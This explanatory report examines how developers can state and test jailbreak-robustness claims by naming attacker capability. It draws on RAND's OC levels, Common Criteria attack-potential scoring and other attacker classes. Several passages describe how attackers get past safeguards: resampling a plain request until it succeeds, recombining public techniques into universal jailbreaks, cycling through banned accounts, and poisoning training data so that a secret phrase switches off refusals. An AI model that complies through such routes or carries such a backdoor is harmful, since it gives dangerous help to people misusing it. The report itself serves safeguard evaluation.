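# Attacker capability levels for testing jailbreak defenses

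## Why a claim of jailbreak robustness must name an attacker

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that keep the model from giving dangerous help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jailbreaker seeking instructions for building weapons. Developers of the most capable models worry chiefly about help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, and they publish statements about how well their safeguards hold. A robustness claim should state which attackers the safeguards withstand and under what conditions. Security engineers commonly describe the skill, money, time and access of the attacker a defense should stop, but many statements about jailbreaks don't mention an attacker.

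### Jailbreaks, stolen weights and layers of safeguards

A jailbreaker sends text to a model running on someone else's machines and reads the replies. A thief instead copies the model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn inputs into outputs, from the developer's network, and can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft. Theft requires different defenses, such as hardened servers and vetted staff, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves it out of scope. The distinction between jailbreaking and theft also matters for attacker scales, because RAND, an American policy research institute, designed its five attacker levels with weight theft in mind.

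Users can reach a hosted model only through an app or a programming interface, while its weights stay on the provider's machines. Such a model usually has several layers of safeguards. One is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good refusals and on human ratings of its answers until it declines requests such as how to acquire a dangerous pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of large AI developers, notes that this training changes surface behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak can therefore still reach that capability. Separate classifiers screen requests and answers and block what looks dangerous, along with some legitimate science.

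Staff or software monitoring a user's requests over time may notice someone gathering the knowledge for a weapon, even when no single prompt sets off a filter. The developer can then close the account. Identity checks require users to prove who they are before the developer opens an account or unlocks certain capabilities.

Attackers need different skills and resources to get past each of these layers. Refusal training and classifiers mostly stop people who are bad at writing jailbreaks. Bans take away accounts, so they most hinder attackers who need thousands of attempts, while identity checks hinder anyone who cannot get a second identity. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, observes that current evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and do not cover access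 controls and monitoring after release. A red team (people or programs that attack a system with permission) using an account that nobody will ban can make repeated attempts without the risk of losing access that real attackers face.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has hardly any of these layers. The user runs it on private hardware, where the developer cannot see requests, ban the user or patch weaknesses found later. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user can train it away. Hosting sites can take copies down, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a real barrier to casual users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's own attacks on models, reported solid progress on some closed models and far less where attackers can alter the weights directly. The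 main protections for an open-weight model are the effort needed to retrain it and any gaps in its dangerous knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers of such models have the most urgent need to describe their attackers in advance, because they cannot undo a release. The discussion from here on is mainly about hosted models, where the defender can watch attackers and respond.

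### What the usual measures leave out

Researchers usually report jailbreak tests as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a usable answer. The figure looks like a property of the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much of it comes from the tester's choices, above all the number of tries. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to some request with probability *p* each time. An attacker who sends the request *K* times succeeds at least once with probability

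1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that comes to 98%. The 392 is from a published comparison that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had only one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested requests without any jailbreak. They took 160 requests from an earlier study, in which Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, had complied with 31% on a single try. They sent each request 50 times in its plain form, with the model set to give more random answers, and got at least one success on 83%. The best jailbreak method in the earlier study had reached 88%. Many of the requests were fairly harmless and the two studies used different judges, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, repeating a plain request takes no skill, and it worked almost as often as the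 best jailbreak method.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success, can also distort the rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each yield to half of all attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The difference arises because the judge more often counts failures as successes on the first system and successes as failures on the second.

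They propose first writing down a threat model with three parts: the criteria for success, the range of harmful requests that matter, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's constraints, resources and information. An attack success rate then estimates the probability of success under that threat model, and comparing two rates makes sense only when the underlying probabilities are comparable. Zhang finds that work on misuse risk before release routinely leaves the attacker implicit or specifies it inconsistently. Without that information, a 1% success rate could describe an amateur's single attempt or a laboratory's best effort.

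Some testers instead count universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that each work on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than a single toxic remark. Someone building a weapon has many questions, so a universal jailbreak is closer to the real danger than a single harmful answer. The threshold for "most" varies between studies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, sets it at a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains of weapons and cyber misuse.

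Their results also show how much the count depends on who is attacking. They tested each model, at the same threshold, against 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques and 500 combinations that experts had put together. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the models resist people who recombine known tricks, but weaker evidence that they resist a determined specialist, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to the model's replies. They also state that passing their test does not guarantee security. The AI Security Institute, whose staff search for new attacks, reports finding a universal jailbreak in every system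 it has tested, although the expert time needed has risen for some models.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests its model on a fixed list of 1,000 jailbreak prompts from public forums, each with a different harmful request. The model refuses 990 of them and gives usable answers to the other 10. The company announces that its model is robust and resists 99% of attacks. A professional red-teamer then finds a universal jailbreak within one working day, and an amateur with no experience finds one after trying every evening for a month.

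| Attacker the speaker has in mind | Is "the model is robust" true? |
|---|---|
| Someone who pastes in one public prompt and gives up | Yes, about 99 times in 100 |
| An amateur with one evening | Yes, on this evidence |
| An amateur with a month | No |
| An expert with one hour | Nobody has checked |
| An expert with a day | No |

The company and its critics could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether it is robust, because they have different attackers in mind. Running the list again would not settle the disagreement. Nor would it be enough for the company to specify amateurs, because the amateur got as far as the expert by spending more time. If the company also closed accounts after five suspicious requests, the amateur might need dozens of accounts to continue for the month, and the third row could change to "yes" for anyone unable to get that many.

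Real defenses have shown the same gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

They conclude from this that testers should do more than name an attacker. In their view, a tester should assume the strongest attacker, who knows how the defense works and has ample computing power, and should call a defense robust only if that attacker fails. Cryptographers work this way, and a defense that passed would also hold against weaker attackers. But nearly every jailbreak defense would fail this test. At the time of the talk, Davies and the institute's team had broken every model they had tried, but one had taken them about ten minutes and another, released six months later,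 more than seven hours. Calling both "not robust" is accurate, but it leaves out the difference in effort, which a developer worried about amateurs most needs to know.

### What makes a claim testable

A usable description of an attacker covers skill, money, time, people, access and persistence. Skill includes both domain knowledge, such as biology or hacking, and jailbreaking skill, which is the ability to get past safeguards. An attacker may have one without the other. A trained virologist may be very bad at jailbreaking, and a skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether the protocol a model produces would work. Money buys accounts, computing power and hired help, and members of a group can divide the work and check each other's results.

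Access means what the attacker can use: a free chat window, a programming interface, a service for fine-tuning the model, or a vetted researcher's account with looser filters. GovAI recommends that developers report on each major access arrangement separately, since the same model may have different safeguards in each. Persistence is the willingness to keep trying after refusals and to return after a ban. Zhang uses slightly different categories: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Zhang compares fixing these in advance to registering an analysis plan before a medical trial.

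The AI Security Institute advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, and adds that such statements are more valuable if they name the threat actors and the assumptions. One reason is that this makes them testable, meaning that a practical experiment could refute them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that in computer security generally, people can observe a break-in, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the successful attack may not have happened yet. For the same reason, a prediction that someone will break a system can't be refuted unless it has a deadline.

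One jailbreak should be enough to refute the claim that a model is robust. But if the company making the claim didn't name an attacker beforehand, it can always reply that whoever broke the model was more skilled or more patient than anyone it had in mind. Herley makes the related point that when engineers derive security goals from assumed attacker capabilities, they can observe whether a system meets those goals. An attacker may still do something outside the assumptions, and the engineers then learn that their goals were not sufficient.

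A testable claim about the invented model might be that a person with a biology degree and no jailbreaking experience, who has $1,000, one ordinary account at a time and 40 hours, will not find a method that obtains usable answers to more than 75% of a stated list of requests. The company could hire twenty such people to test this. A single success would refute the claim as worded. Twenty failures would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it: if each person had a 14% chance of success, all twenty would still fail about one time in twenty. The test would take 800 hours of paid work, which a large developer can easily afford. A company cannot hire a state intelligence service for two years to run the same test, so a claim of robustness against one has to rest largely on argument.

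## Starting from RAND's five levels of attacker capacity

A developer who has to specify an attacker can start from the five levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts attacks on AI companies by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and access behind each attack. Applying the levels to jailbreaks requires knowing how RAND arrived at them and which parts are specific to weight theft.

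| Level and title | People and skill | Time | Budget up to | Infrastructure at the start | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
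| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks | None for outsiders, a great deal for insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying, physical operations and other trades | One year | $10 million | Vast, plus state powers such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not specified |
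| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state powers | Built up over decades |

The figures are rough ceilings, so an attack belongs to a level if it is about as capable as the description or somewhat weaker. RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and some are far apart. Between OC2 and OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold and the team grows from one person to ten. Two good hackers with $50,000 exceed OC2 and therefore count as OC3, although they have only a twentieth of OC3's budget.

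### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, industry specialists and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies, and defined the five levels with their help. The researchers then listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, which they call attack vectors. These range from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its use against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for uses that are not public.

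The experts then rated each vector from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. The imagined target was an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. These are seven of the 38 rows:

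| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Making a system run code by means of a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distillation (training a copy on the model's answers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
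| Break-in by armed intruders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by an army | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In RAND's ratings, an OC1 attacker scores above 1 on 10 of the 38 vectors, OC2 on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all of them. The ratings are expert judgments, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the published scores as a rough center of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the ratings for the lower three levels are better supported.

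RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and used the ratings to decide which defenses belong in each. Each level lists the measures a company needs against the attacker with the same number. RAND initially placed each measure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the vector it protects against. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so by this rule protection against bribed staff starts at SL3. Protection against armed break-ins starts at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because defenses interact and a capable attacker may get past any one of them.

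The security levels are cumulative and become very demanding. SL1 is mostly standard products and sensible passwords. SL3 adds a program for catching disloyal employees, and SL5 requires a company to keep all weights not in production use on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

RAND describes the attackers in figures but is vaguer about how reliably a defense must stop them. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, an assessment of AI companies' safety policies, criticizes RAND for quantifying the attacker but giving no probability for "likely". Readers might therefore disagree about whether a system that stops 60% of OC2 operations meets the standard. A jailbreak claim would have the same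 problem if it named an attacker precisely and then said the safeguards "should" hold.

### How to read a level

Each level has a title, but RAND states that the definition overrides it. The difference matters most at the lowest level, OC1, whose "amateur" already has some professional expertise in information security. Someone with none is less capable than OC1 describes. OC1 also includes experienced hackers when they attack without choosing a target. The levels classify operations rather than people or organizations, and one organization can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities, so a developer who claims to withstand "state actors" could mean OC4 or OC5.

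RAND defines each level to include all the capabilities of the levels below it. This lets a defender speak of "OC3 and below" and add each new set of measures to the last. But it also combines several separate qualities into a single scale. Zhang notes that RAND considers headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time when it describes each group. A rich person with no technical skill, for example, has the budget of OC3 but less skill than OC1. RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification, and advises readers to pick the level that fits best and then adjust their defenses where their own attacker differs.

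Insiders fit awkwardly into RAND's levels. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and no hacking experience but has a staff login. RAND places such people in OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. The necessary measures overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets. A level's score on each vector also reflects the member who is best at that vector. OC3's scores therefore combine abilities that perhaps no single OC3 attacker has, which probably explains some of the jump from 15 to 29 vectors between OC2 and OC3.

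Each score describes a single operation against a single target, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the total chance that somebody succeeds. Suppose ten groups each try a vector with a 20% chance of success, the top of RAND's lowest score. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Attempts on the same company are not really independent. A defense that stops one group may stop the others too, which would make the true figure lower. Still, a vector with a score of 1 can be a serious risk if enough people try it, and RAND's starting rule would leave protection against it out of the matching security level. The problem is larger for jailbreaks, because few groups can run an OC4 operation, while any amateur with an internet connection can use a popular chatbot.

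RAND also warns that price, which analysts often use to rate attacks, is misleading when the attacker is a state. State agencies stockpile attack tools and use each one many times, so another operation costs far less than developing the tool from nothing. For example, analysts might say that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code on someone's computer through the Chrome browser. If an agency used that tool in 20 operations, each would account for $25,000 of the price, and a twenty-first would cost little beyond staff time, though it would risk exposing the tool. Price is more informative about attackers who have to buy or build everything for the occasion, as OC1 attackers do by definition.

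### Moving the levels to another asset

In July 2026, RAND applied the levels to the techniques and know-how that make a company's AI systems better or cheaper, rather than to model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how a company can protect this knowledge. An employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation, whereas copying a leading model's weights means moving terabytes of data.

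The researchers kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged and revised the rest of the framework. Twenty experts rated the feasibility of the attacks again, this time with insights as the target. The list of attack vectors grew to 44, with 38 from the earlier report and six new ones, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting staff to reveal secrets in conversation, and exploiting what former employees know. To avoid confusion, the researchers relabeled the original security levels WSL, for weights, and wrote a parallel set called ISL, for insights.

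The main defense also changed, because a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories. The insight levels therefore rely on compartments, which limit how much any one person or system holds. At ISL2, the company informally shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and at ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones.

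Some ratings also seem to have changed. In 2024 the experts gave OC1 attackers a 1 for attacks through outside code that a company builds into its own software. In the newer study, experts judged compromises of the software supply chain feasible even for OC1. The new asset, the different experts or the time between the studies may explain this. Either way, an attacker level's estimated chance of success can change even when its definition stays the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also leave each company to decide which insights to protect and against whom, so a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 but only ISL2.

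Other researchers have applied the levels more broadly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, keeps the OC5 attacker but extends protection to a company's research and software, the data that goes into its models and the answers they produce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the levels for people who use AI to attack other organizations. Its nine scenarios include ransomware attacks at OC3 and disruption of infrastructure at OC4.

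The attackers in those scenarios misuse a model, as jailbreakers do. But their level describes how well they can break into a victim's network, which is close to what RAND had in mind. It doesn't indicate how easily they could get help from a model with strong safeguards. All three projects are a reasonable precedent for keeping the attackers and rewriting the attacks and defenses. However, RAND's own extension had the advantage that most ways of stealing weights are also ways of stealing insights, while jailbreaking has much less in common with either kind of theft.

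### Where jailbreaking differs from theft

Unlike an outside weight thief, a jailbreaker doesn't have to break into the company's systems, because they are already a customer with lawful access. Much of RAND's advice is to reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, but a company can't do the same for a chat window it sells to the public. RAND's study excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs and considered prompt attacks only where they make a system run code or otherwise help a thief, so its experts did not rate jailbreaking at any level.

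A few of the SL measures would still hinder jailbreakers, although RAND chose them to protect the weights. SL2 includes training a model against hostile inputs, and SL3 adds blocking suspicious queries and limiting how much one account can use the model. A company that met SL3 would have good reason to think its servers could withstand a criminal syndicate, but would have learned little about how its model responds to a persistent customer with a clever prompt.

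Many of the powers that set OC4 and OC5 apart, such as the ability to send burglars or tap telephones, don't make a model more likely to comply with a prompt. An intelligence agency could bribe an employee to switch off a classifier, but that would be a failure of the company's internal security that better refusal training would not have prevented. Some powers do help with jailbreaking, since stolen logins can replace banned accounts and money buys computing power and skilled people's time. It is much less clear that 1,000 people would find a jailbreak that ten good ones had missed, so the upper levels may differ less for jailbreaks than for theft.

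RAND describes its lower levels, OC1 to OC3, in terms of expertise in information security, whereas someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs jailbreaking skill and knowledge of biology. A virologist who has never worked in security falls below the OC1 description, while a ransomware gang fits OC3 even if none of its members knows any biology. If both obtained the same jailbreak, the virologist would probably be more dangerous, so a scale that ranks the gang higher is a poor guide to the risk of biological misuse.

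RAND's units of time are also too coarse. The AI Security Institute broke one model in ten minutes and another in seven hours. Both times are well within the several days that RAND allows at OC1, although the institute's team had much more relevant skill than an OC1 attacker. A developer who converted "several days" into a fixed number of test hours would still need finer steps to tell the two models apart.

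Finally, theft and jailbreaking succeed in different ways. A developer cannot take back weights once a thief has copied them, but a jailbreaker collects answers one at a time, and the developer can ban the account or patch the method along the way. Anyone adding a row for jailbreaking to RAND's ratings would first have to decide whether an operation is one prompt, the life of one account or a month of attempts, and how many usable answers make it a success. The same OC1 attacker might score 5 for getting a single forbidden answer and 1 for finding a universal jailbreak that still works a month later.

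## Borrowing from military, certification and cryptographic attacker classes

RAND's levels describe an attacker's skill and resources. Engineers in other fields have classified attackers by their methods, by the effort a particular successful attack required, or by what the attacker can send and see. A jailbreak tester could borrow from several of these schemes, though they differ widely in how people check a claim that a defense resists a given class of attacker.

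### Using, finding or creating a weakness

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, sorts cyber attackers into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Higher tiers have more money and larger teams, but the tiers differ mainly in how attackers obtain vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone into a system. Tier I attackers run tools that other people wrote, and Tier II attackers can write their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities. Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new vulnerabilities, and those in Tier IV work in larger, better organized teams.

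Attackers in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities that a system did not already have. Between 1976 and 1984, for example, 16 bugged IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet agents had replaced one bar in each with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. The Americans learned of the bugs only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service.

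| Tiers | What the attacker does | The Board's view of defense | A jailbreaking counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Uses known vulnerabilities | Good defenses can stop them | Pastes in a public jailbreak or adapts one |
| III and IV | Finds new vulnerabilities | Fixing known weaknesses is not enough, so defenders must also limit the damage | Discovers an unpublished jailbreak |
| V and VI | Creates vulnerabilities | Full defense is impossible, so governments must also deter attacks | Tampers with training data so that a secret phrase switches off refusals |

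The Board set no pass mark for any tier, and it could not find useful metrics in the Department or in industry. Its main evidence came from red teams. Small teams with little time and publicly available tools disrupted military exercises so badly that the organizers usually had to restart without the cyberattack. A claim that a system withstands low-tier attackers is at least easy to refute, because a single break-in with a downloaded tool is enough.

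A jailbreak tester could work through the tiers in the same way, first replaying public jailbreaks, then letting people adapt them, and then paying specialists to look for new ones. The random and expert combinations that Timm and colleagues tried would mostly belong to Tier II, since the team built them largely from public techniques. Prompting the model and monitoring accounts can't reliably uncover a secret phrase planted in training, so a claim about Tiers V and VI would need evidence about the company's data and staff.

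Developers can also apply these tiers to real attacks. They cannot see a jailbreaker's budget, but they can often tell from their logs whether a prompt copies a public one. The Defense Science Board warns that capable attackers use the lowest-tier method that works and keep their best techniques hidden. The same applies to jailbreaking, so developers can't conclude from logs full of public jailbreaks that only amateurs are attacking.

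However, the tiers are a poor guide to effort. Finding a new vulnerability in well-tested software usually takes expertise, but finding a new jailbreak may take only a lucky choice of words. The amateur in the earlier hypothetical, who found a universal jailbreak after a month of working in the evenings, would be in Tier III by method but Tier I or below by skill.

### An adversary that every site must defeat

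Nuclear regulators describe a particular adversary and require every site to be able to defeat it. They call this description a design basis threat, just as engineers speak of the "design basis" earthquake that a plant must survive. In the public version from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the attackers are well trained and willing to die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may have help from an insider, and can attack at several points at once. The Commission keeps the number of attackers and the details of their equipment secret.

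It tests the claim by staging a mock attack on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A trained team plays the adversary, and the guards must stop it from disabling the equipment that prevents serious damage to the reactor core. The guards know an exercise is coming, which makes the test easier than a real attack, but it is still a live test against the stated adversary that a plant can fail.

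For jailbreaks, the most useful feature may be that the plant's owner doesn't choose the adversary. If AI developers each pick their own attacker, they can pick weak ones, and nobody can compare their claims. A regulator or an industry body could prevent this by setting a common adversary. The Commission also doesn't require plant owners to defend against an enemy state, because it treats that as the government's job. A similar rule for AI could, for example, make developers responsible for stopping amateurs and criminal groups and leave foreign intelligence services to the government.

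The secrecy is harder to copy. If a developer announced that its safeguards withstand an attacker with 50 accounts, attackers would know to use more. A regulator could keep that figure private and still run the test, but outside researchers could no longer check the claim. Attack frequency is another difficulty, since a plant may never face a real assault while a popular chatbot faces jailbreakers every day. Stopping nine mock attacks out of ten might be a good result for guards, but a chatbot that stopped nine equally dangerous jailbreakers out of ten would soon give somebody dangerous help.

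### Adding up the effort behind a break

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. An independent laboratory evaluates the product, and a separate body issues the certificate. The laboratory looks for weaknesses, attacks the product, and scores how much each successful attack demanded of the attacker. This score, called attack potential, is the sum of points for five factors. The points table is in the evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022).

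Suppose an experienced jailbreaker spends seven weeks attacking a hosted model that has refusal training, classifiers and account bans. The jailbreaker relies on published papers and documentation, and writes elaborate attack programs. For three of those weeks, the jailbreaker sends prompts to the live model and uses up 60 accounts as the developer closes them. The jailbreaker ends up with a universal jailbreak at the 75% threshold.

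| Factor | Range of points | The invented jailbreak | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to one day) to 19 (over six months) | Seven weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded secrets) | Public information | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult access) | Three weeks and 60 accounts | 4 |
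| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Specialized programs | 4 |
| Total | | | 21 |

The window of opportunity depends partly on how many samples of the product the attack uses up. The manual's criterion was written for hardware destroyed during an attack, so counting each closed account as a used sample adapts it.

The total determines the attack potential an attacker needs: Basic for 0 to 9 points, Enhanced-Basic for 10 to 13, Moderate for 14 to 19, High for 20 to 24, and Beyond High from 25. At 21 points, this jailbreak requires High potential. The developer could still claim resistance to attackers of Moderate potential, as long as nobody finds an attack that scores 19 or lower, but a claim of resistance to High would fail. A single successful attack at or below the claimed level fails the assessment, and claims of jailbreak resistance should be refutable in much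 the same way.

Account bans also raise the score, whereas an attack success rate usually doesn't reflect them. If the model stayed the same but the developer never closed accounts, the jailbreaker could use a single account without fear of losing it, and the window of opportunity would score 0. The total would fall to 17, which is Moderate, and the developer could claim resistance only to Enhanced-Basic attackers.

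On the same table, the model in the earlier example, which had no bans, gets 6 points for the professional who broke it in a day and 4 for the amateur who took a month. According to the manual, attackers can often substitute one factor for another, such as expertise for time, and the points put these factors on a single scale. By this measure, the amateur's attack was easier. Both scores are low in the Basic range, so the model would fail at every level in the scheme.

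Common Criteria warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology, and some of them look wrong for jailbreaks. An attack that uses up 99 accounts gets 4 points for its window of opportunity, while one that uses up 100 gets 10. Those 6 extra points equal the gap between a layman and an expert, although buying one more account may take a minute. They would also raise the invented jailbreak from 21 points to 27, beyond the top of the scale. Evaluators may choose values in between when a case is close to a boundary, which reduces the jump but leaves more to their judgment.

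The scoring of time is again too coarse, since the AI Security Institute's ten-minute and seven-hour breaks would both score 0. Motivation gets no points because it is hard to quantify, so a jailbreaker's persistence affects the total only through the hours and accounts they use.

Evaluators of other technologies have had similar problems. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes work at an industry body that certifies secure chips and the software on them. Evaluators there use a version of the table made for smartcards, which focuses on physical attacks and suits connected devices badly. Connected devices face mainly remote attacks, and their makers can patch them regularly, as with hosted models. People apply the smartcard table beyond its intended use because there are few accepted alternatives.

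Unlike the general table, the smartcard table scores finding an attack separately from using it again, which would help jailbreak testers. A prompt might take seven weeks to develop but less than a minute for anyone to paste in, and a single total of 21 would not show that difference. The tables also assign different point ranges to each attacker level. If the lowest score for a successful attack is 21, the product resists Moderate attackers according to the general table, but only Enhanced-Basic ones according to the smartcard table. Testers therefore need to report which table they used with each score.

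O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating the time needed to find and exploit a vulnerability. If an agent can do in a day what took a person seven weeks, the invented jailbreak loses its 7 points for time, and perhaps some of its points for expertise. The developer's claim would then be out of date even though the safeguards had not changed.

A standards committee is adapting the table to some AI systems. The proposal, posted by BSI as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, covers deep-learning image recognition for uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars. The proposers argue that evaluators can't apply the general table to such systems without modification or more guidance. They want to restate the five factors using measures researchers already report: whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much computing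 time an attack needs, and how many queries it sends. Jailbreak testers could already record computing time and query counts.

Their other concern is the size of the literature. From 2022 to 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A laboratory with a few months for a low-level evaluation cannot read them all, but it could use a score to skip attacks that require more than the stated attacker has. A jailbreak tester has the same problem and could choose which attacks to try the same way.

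The committee responsible for the new standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, reported in its *Liaison Statement* (2026) that the standard was still a working draft in March 2026. The committee is also studying whether the idea of a fixed product under evaluation fits cloud services and AI. A laboratory evaluates a particular version of a smartcard, but the developer of a hosted model may change a classifier the week after the test. The general standard is also changing, so a laboratory should state the edition it used. ISO (2026) published a new edition of its counterpart to the manual in May, and Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists the latest corrections to the 2022 manual as mandatory.

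*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risk in machine-learning systems such as those in autonomous vehicles, uses four separate values for effort and damage, on the grounds that no single value can represent the attacker's effort. Jailbreak testers would likewise do well to publish the five separate ratings beside any total, so that a reader who thinks the table gives accounts too much weight can recalculate the total.

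### Means, inside knowledge and effort

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power grids, has four levels in words instead of points. Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg (2020), in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, quote them as protection against

- SL1: casual or coincidental violation
- SL2: intentional violation using simple means
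- SL3: intentional violation using sophisticated means
- SL4: intentional violation using sophisticated means with resources.

These levels share the abbreviation SL with RAND's security levels but are a separate scheme. The standard lists technical requirements for each level, and an assessor checks whether a system meets them, so a factory can reach SL3 without anyone having attacked it by sophisticated means. The wording is also loose enough that two assessors could easily disagree about whether a particular jailbreak is simple or sophisticated.

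Two features of the standard are still worth borrowing. Its lowest level includes people who do harm without intending to. Chatbots have many such users, like a curious student whose question strays into dangerous chemistry, and testers who think only of attackers may forget them. The standard also distinguishes the level an owner aims for from the level the installed system achieves. If a developer published both, readers could see when a test had fallen short of its goal.

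Mayrhofer and colleagues drew partly on these levels in their scheme for attacks on phones, but split them into two scales, capability and effort. Capability rises from an ordinary user to someone with a developer's knowledge of the system, and then to someone with the manufacturer's keys and access. Effort rises from an individual's resources to an organization's and then a state's. Each scale has three steps, so there are nine kinds of attacker.

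Rating capability and effort separately solves a problem with RAND's scale, which puts a lone disgruntled researcher at the same level as a criminal syndicate. On the grid, the researcher has high capability and an individual's effort, while the syndicate may have an outsider's capability and an organization's effort. The grid doesn't measure knowledge of biology, so a jailbreak tester would need at least one more scale.

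In 1991, Abraham and colleagues at IBM sorted attackers into three classes by knowledge and resources in *Transaction Security System*, an article on hardware that protects financial transactions. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with limited knowledge of the system, who tend to exploit existing weaknesses instead of creating new ones. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders who have specialized training and may have access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organizations that can assemble teams of specialists and may recruit Class II insiders.

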